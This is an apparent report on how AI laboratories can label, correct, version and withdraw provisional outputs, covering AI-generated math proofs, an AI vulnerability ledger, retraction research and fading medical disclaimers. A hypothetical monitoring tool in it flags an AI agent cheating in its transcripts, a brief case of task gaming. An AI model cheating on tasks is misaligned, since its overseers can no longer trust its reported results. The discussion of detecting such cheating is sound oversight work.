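Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard on October 22 and 23, offers a possible compromise. It proposes that large groups list who did what, as laboratory scientists do, with roles such as investigation, validation and writing. Where roles are unclear, it says, the authors should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this. OpenAI could follow this model by crediting its system with the argument and naming a person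 responsible for validation. It probably has enough people to do this for far fewer than 722 manuscripts, which would at least limit each batch to what someone can answer for.

The same meeting recommended that universities give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. This would reward people for work they now do for nothing, though universities, not the laboratory, would provide the reward.

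### From October to December

Formalizing a proof became much faster during the autumn. In early September, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and on November 9 its researchers said the job now took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. In November the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. In the process, it found 96 minor, correctable errors that reviewers had missed in 47 published papers by human mathematicians.

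AI formalizations can be unreliable. In May, Meta's researchers claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the work turned out to be full of errors. Experts examined the Anthropic and Axiom formalizations before saying they were satisfied, and a laboratory should have experts examine its own formalizations too.

OpenAI had promised to add formalizations to the October repository as it obtained them. As of early December, there seems to be no published count of how many of the roughly 216 unformalized solutions have since been formally proved or found to be wrong. The best-documented corrections are the withdrawals and revisions of the first few days. Other researchers had begun to build on the release by then, and Leech and colleagues point to an outside paper that follows up the zeta function result. Anyone who builds on an unformalized result should say so in their paper, so that readers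 can tell which conclusions would fail if that result turned out to be wrong.

A single result that OpenAI released on October 26 received closer scrutiny. It was a proof that a quantum theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. The proof was checked by computer, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). That was less than three weeks after the company had promised better citations. A laboratory could not arrange five experts per result for a batch of 372, but it could do so for the few results that the most other work depends on.

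Faster formalization weakens the case for publishing unformalized proofs, since a laboratory may have to wait only a few days for a checked version. The exception would be a proof that needs definitions or background results nobody has formalized yet. For such a proof, the Advisory Group's suggestion of formalizing the new argument while assuming accepted results is a reasonable compromise.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

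Software flaws create a similar backlog, but with more pressure to deal with it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

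Only about 4% of the 5,083 reports were marked as fixed. The other 96% were not necessarily false alarms, because a maintainer may not have read a report yet, may be working on a fix, or may have fixed the flaw without anybody updating the ledger. Checking the outstanding reports falls to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. If each report took three hours to check, the total would be about 14,600 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to write fixes.

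Software maintainers are less free to ignore a report than mathematicians are to ignore a manuscript, because an unfixed flaw leaves users exposed. Attackers with similar AI tools may find the flaw independently, so holding the reports back would also be risky. Anthropic or any other laboratory can make the reports easier to handle by ranking them by severity and attaching to each a small program that triggers the flaw. Such a program serves much the same purpose as a formal proof, because the maintainer can run it instead of following an argument. A proposed fix would save more time, although the maintainer would still have to check that it broke nothing else.

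Unlike OpenAI's notice, a ledger like this lets outsiders see the backlog and watch whether it grows. It would be more useful if it also counted the reports that maintainers had examined and rejected. If they had rejected 20, then 217 of 237 settled reports (92%) would have been right, and a maintainer would have good reason to open the next one. If they had rejected 800, only 21% would have been right, and Anthropic would need to check its reports much more carefully before sending more.

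## Correcting, replacing and withdrawing what was published

OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. By the time a publisher issues a correction in one place, the first version may have spread to articles, slides, spreadsheets and people's memories, and somebody has to correct each of those separately.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people get a result directly from a laboratory and each passes it to four others, so 500 people have it. The laboratory knows 80 of the first 100 and writes to all of them. If half of those 80 tell everyone they gave the result to, the correction reaches 80 + 160 = 240 people, fewer than half of the 500. Almost all of the people it misses got the result second-hand, and the laboratory doesn't know who they are.

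### Citations of retracted papers

Journals can formally withdraw a paper by retracting it, and public databases list retracted papers, but many researchers go on citing them. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched open-access biomedical articles for passages that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. They found 13,252, and the citing researchers acknowledged the retraction in only 722 (5.4%).

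Citations of retracted work are concentrated on a few papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that, in a random sample of retracted papers, 212 of 397 (53%) had at least one citation dated a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, but one paper had 637 of the 2,210 total. A publisher with limited time should therefore start with the withdrawn results that people use most.

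Publicity seems to make retractions more effective. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar papers still in good standing, and found that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction than little-known ones. Earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider reviewed also support this. After *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 2010, 72% of later citations mentioned the retraction. Few laboratories would want the kind of publicity Wakefield's paper received, but a laboratory that gives a correction much less publicity than the original result should expect the correction to work poorly.

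Reference works can be slower than researchers to respond to retractions. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before somebody removed them or added a warning. Editors fixed citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them, and later when the retracted paper had many academic citations, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

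### People go on using a corrected fact

Reaching everyone would still not be enough, because people who know that a fact was wrong often keep reasoning from it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) tested it with a story about a minibus accident. Students first read that the passengers were elderly, and most later read that they were not. The researchers then asked questions such as why it had been hard to get people out of the bus, and counted the answers that relied on the passengers' age.

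| What the students read | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| A correction | 4.04 |
| A general warning beforehand, then a correction | 3.36 |
| A specific warning beforehand, then a correction | 2.12 |
| A correction saying who the passengers really were | 2.22 |
| A specific warning, then a correction saying who they were | 1.04 |

The correction alone made so little difference that chance could explain it. The general warning, which said that people do not always check facts before releasing them, helped only the students who remembered the correction. The specific warning, which described the continued influence effect and gave two examples, roughly halved the number of references to elderly passengers compared with a correction alone. Telling students that the passengers were really college hockey players worked about as well. The last row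 comes from a second experiment, in which students got both the specific warning and the explanation about hockey players. Of those 42 students, 17 still referred to elderly passengers at least once.

Each group in the first experiment had only 25 students, but *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?* (2024), with 337 participants, also found that a warning beforehand reduced reliance on retracted information. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that correcting a falsehood afterwards worked better than warning people in advance, though both helped.

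A notice that results "may contain errors" is closest to the general warning in the minibus experiment. A more specific one might say: "If we correct this figure, you may keep relying on it. Note now which decisions you base on it, so that you can revisit them." Nobody has tested this wording on provisional outputs. A correction should also give readers a replacement for the old result. For example, if a laboratory withdraws the claim that an agent cheated in 13.5% of transcripts, it should add that the true figure was 5% and that the difference was due to false alarms.

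### The preprint that MIT disowned

In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams using the tool had supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data*. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to the paper, as Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes.

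MIT began a confidential review of a student's paper in early February 2025. On May 16, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting discussions and forecasts even though no journal had published it. They asked people to stop relying on its findings.

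MIT understood that only an author could submit a withdrawal request to arXiv, the server that hosted the paper. The student had not done so when MIT told him to, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv later removed it, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the findings. A laboratory that uses an outside repository, as mathematicians asked OpenAI to do, should decide beforehand who can withdraw a result if its author leaves or refuses.

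The Atlantic's note is a good example of a correction attached to a copy, since anyone who opens the old episode sees it. MIT's statement did not list the works that had relied on the paper, so readers of those works could not learn from it which conclusions to recheck. Privacy law also prevented MIT from publishing the outcome of its review. Readers learned to discard the 44% figure but did not get a better estimate to replace it. The minibus students were in the same situation when they kept thinking about elderly passengers.

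### Maintaining a release

Before the first release, a laboratory should decide how to number versions. One simple rule is to change the first digit when users need to recheck their conclusions and the second digit for everything else. It also has to record which version of the tool produced each output. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI advice on mental health, froze its lists of treatments as version 1.0.0 with checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. It could not do the same for the 41 AI models it audited. Only 5 came as dated snapshots, and developers can update some of the others without notice. A laboratory that uses another company's model as a grader has the same problem, and should at least record the model's name and the date of each run.

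Every version needs a permanent address, and the laboratory should leave withdrawn versions in place with a notice at the top. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation did this with its old guidance, *Experimental statistics*, which now opens with the date it was replaced. *Dataset Lifecycle Statuses and Statistical Types*, from the British health service agency NHSBSA, includes a "retired" label for datasets that are no longer updated but remain available for reference and audit. If the laboratory deletes a file instead, people who used it can't check whether their copy was the faulty one. However, if an output contains an accusation against a named person, the laboratory should remove the accusation and leave only the notice.

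The notice also has to be inside the file, because many people work from saved copies. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) studied 238 documents that cited retracted papers and found that most of the citations were positive, despite clear retraction notices on the publisher's website.

AI models now read published work too. Gracia looked for 38,422 retracted papers in a scientific dataset used to train language models. He estimated that the dataset contained about 12,200 of them, and that it contained no mention of the retraction for 79% of those. He also examined corrections to European Union laws, such as one to the French text of a directive that raised the minimum time employers must keep certain records from one year to two. When he showed five AI models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, about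 as often as by guessing. When each version had a date and a label saying which was the correction, the four larger models picked the right one 99% to 100% of the time.

This test was easy because the label nearly stated the answer, and it does not show that labels in training data would help. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement, and an AI model did nearly all of the reading and judging. But adding a date and a status to every row of a file takes very little work, and they may be the only part of a correction that a program reads.

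The laboratory should keep a list of its own results that depend on each output, and invite others to add theirs. It should also let people register for corrections when they download a file. To protect people it cannot reach, such as someone who saved a copy and never came back, the laboratory should put an expiry date in the file. If the laboratory has not rechecked the output by that date, users should stop relying on it.

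All of these come together in the change log. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier for low accuracy, it gave no new error figures, so a teacher could not tell how much to doubt an old verdict. A log entry for the invented cheating detector could be much more useful:

> Version 2.0 (November 9, 2026) replaces version 1.0 (October 12), which we have withdrawn. We reported that the agent cheated in 13.5% of 1,000 transcripts, but that was the share our tool flagged. People have now read all 1,000 and found that the agent cheated in 5%. Our figure was too high because 95 of the tool's 135 flags were false alarms. We ask readers to recheck any comparison between agents, and any limit or policy, that uses the 13.5%. The flags on individual transcripts have not changed. The error also affected our October summary table, which we corrected today, and a forecast of monitoring costs, which we will correct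 by November 20. We emailed all 38 registered users about the error, but three addresses failed. This version expires on February 9, 2027, unless we publish a new check before then.

The entry gives the replacement figure and the reason for the error alongside the withdrawal. It also specifies what users can keep, since anyone who used the flags only to choose which transcripts to read has nothing to redo.

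### Ending the provisional label

A provisional label should end when the laboratory has validated the output for a stated use or given up on it. A review by Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation recommended replacing the label "experimental statistics" with a clearer one. The regulator's *Clarifying National Statistics*, published in June 2023, describes how it tested alternatives in a staff workshop, interviews with six users and eight other outsiders, and discussions with 21 government analysts. People preferred "development" to "testing" and wanted the word "official" in the label. There was also a strong view that producers should not use the label to flag poor quality.

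These were small tests of what people liked and understood, and they do not show that anyone uses figures differently under the new name. But readers can tell from "official statistics in development" that somebody is supposed to finish the work. The published development plan has to state who is doing the work, why, what they will do and when, and producers must explain how users can take part. The Office for Statistics Regulation also limits when producers can use the label. Producers should publish an early trial of a method as research, without the label, and they don't need it for a minor change to an existing series.

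After its review, the producer drops the label, stops the series or continues developing it. If it drops the label, it also has to explain the figures' strengths and limitations. Without a firm date in the plan, development could go on for years.

The Government Analysis Function's *Publishing official statistics in development* leaves the decision to remove the label to the producer alone. An AI laboratory also decides alone when to remove a warning, and has more to gain commercially from doing so. When the regulator tested a statement in which producers said they had reviewed their own figures, people were sceptical and wanted evidence. A laboratory should therefore publish its validation results on the day it removes the warning.

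The regulator controls accreditation, a higher status, and drafted a notice for suspending it. The notice lists the date, the main problems and the conditions for a new review, and the producer adds a plan for fixing the problems. A laboratory could use the same form when it finds that an output it had called validated does not meet that description.

The laboratory can also remove the provisional label for one use before another. The cheating detector finds 40 of 50 cheats, so after a second test on new transcripts the laboratory might reasonably call it validated for choosing which transcripts to read first. Its flags would still be provisional as evidence of how often an agent cheats.

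### Warnings that disappear

Sometimes a warning disappears without a published validation. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 AI models 500 medical questions, three times each, in early 2025. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice.

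| Release year of the models | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline is less smooth than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other eight models from that year averaged just over 1%.

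Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%.

More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers with images. Improving on last year's model does not validate a model for medical advice, even if it arguably makes warnings less necessary. Sharma and colleagues could not tell from outside which design changes had removed the disclaimers. A developer might have removed them deliberately, or they might have disappeared during training for some other purpose.

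Studies from 2026 give very different figures for disclaimers, mainly because researchers count different things. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice as a disclaimer. Both results can be right, because a model can tell every patient to see a doctor without mentioning its own limits.

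Flathers and colleagues measured the two separately in November 2026. In 35,055 answers about mental health, 85% recommended a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The first figure may be too high, because an AI judge did the counting and people who checked a sample found such advice less often than it did. More than half of the 41 models gave disclaimers in under 2% of their answers. The researchers saw no clear pattern across generations, but some product lines changed a lot. These are the rates when the question was in a patient's own words:

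| Older model | Disclaimers | Newer model | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27% | Kimi K3 | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 51% |
| Grok 4.3 | 56% | Grok 4.6 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% |

How often models include disclaimers also depends on the type of input. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a paper on back pain, reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers that involved images.

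How much patients lose when a disclaimer disappears is debatable, since a standard notice may do little to change behaviour. A worse problem is that outsiders can't tell whether the developer removed it for a reason. A laboratory can prevent this by counting warnings when it tests each new version before release, and by logging each removal separately with the evidence for it.

### Signs of misuse

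To find out whether people are citing an output without its caveat, a publisher can randomly sample, say, 50 recent works that mention it and read the surrounding passage in each. Searching for keywords is quicker but unreliable. When Hsiao and Schneider searched citing sentences for words such as "retract", "withdraw" and "error", 74 of the 243 hits had nothing to do with a retraction, including some about withdrawal symptoms.

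A threshold in a policy is a more serious sign, because staff will apply it without looking at the warning. The publisher can search university rules, tenders and company policies for the tool's name next to a number. Users who ask what score counts as a fail are probably drafting such a rule. Thresholds also cause trouble when the tool changes. Suppose a university sends every essay that a detector scores above 0.98 to a misconduct hearing, and 1% of honest essays score that high. If a new version raises this to 2%, the university will accuse twice as many honest students without having changed its rule.

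Automated use shows up in the server's records as requests that arrive at exact intervals day and night, or as downloads of the data file by users who never open the page with the warning. Repeated requests for a withdrawn version mean that some program is still acting on it. The publisher should first try to reach the program's owner, in case people depend on the program, for example to decide which patients a nurse checks. It can then make the server return "withdrawn" instead of a score, so that the program fails visibly.
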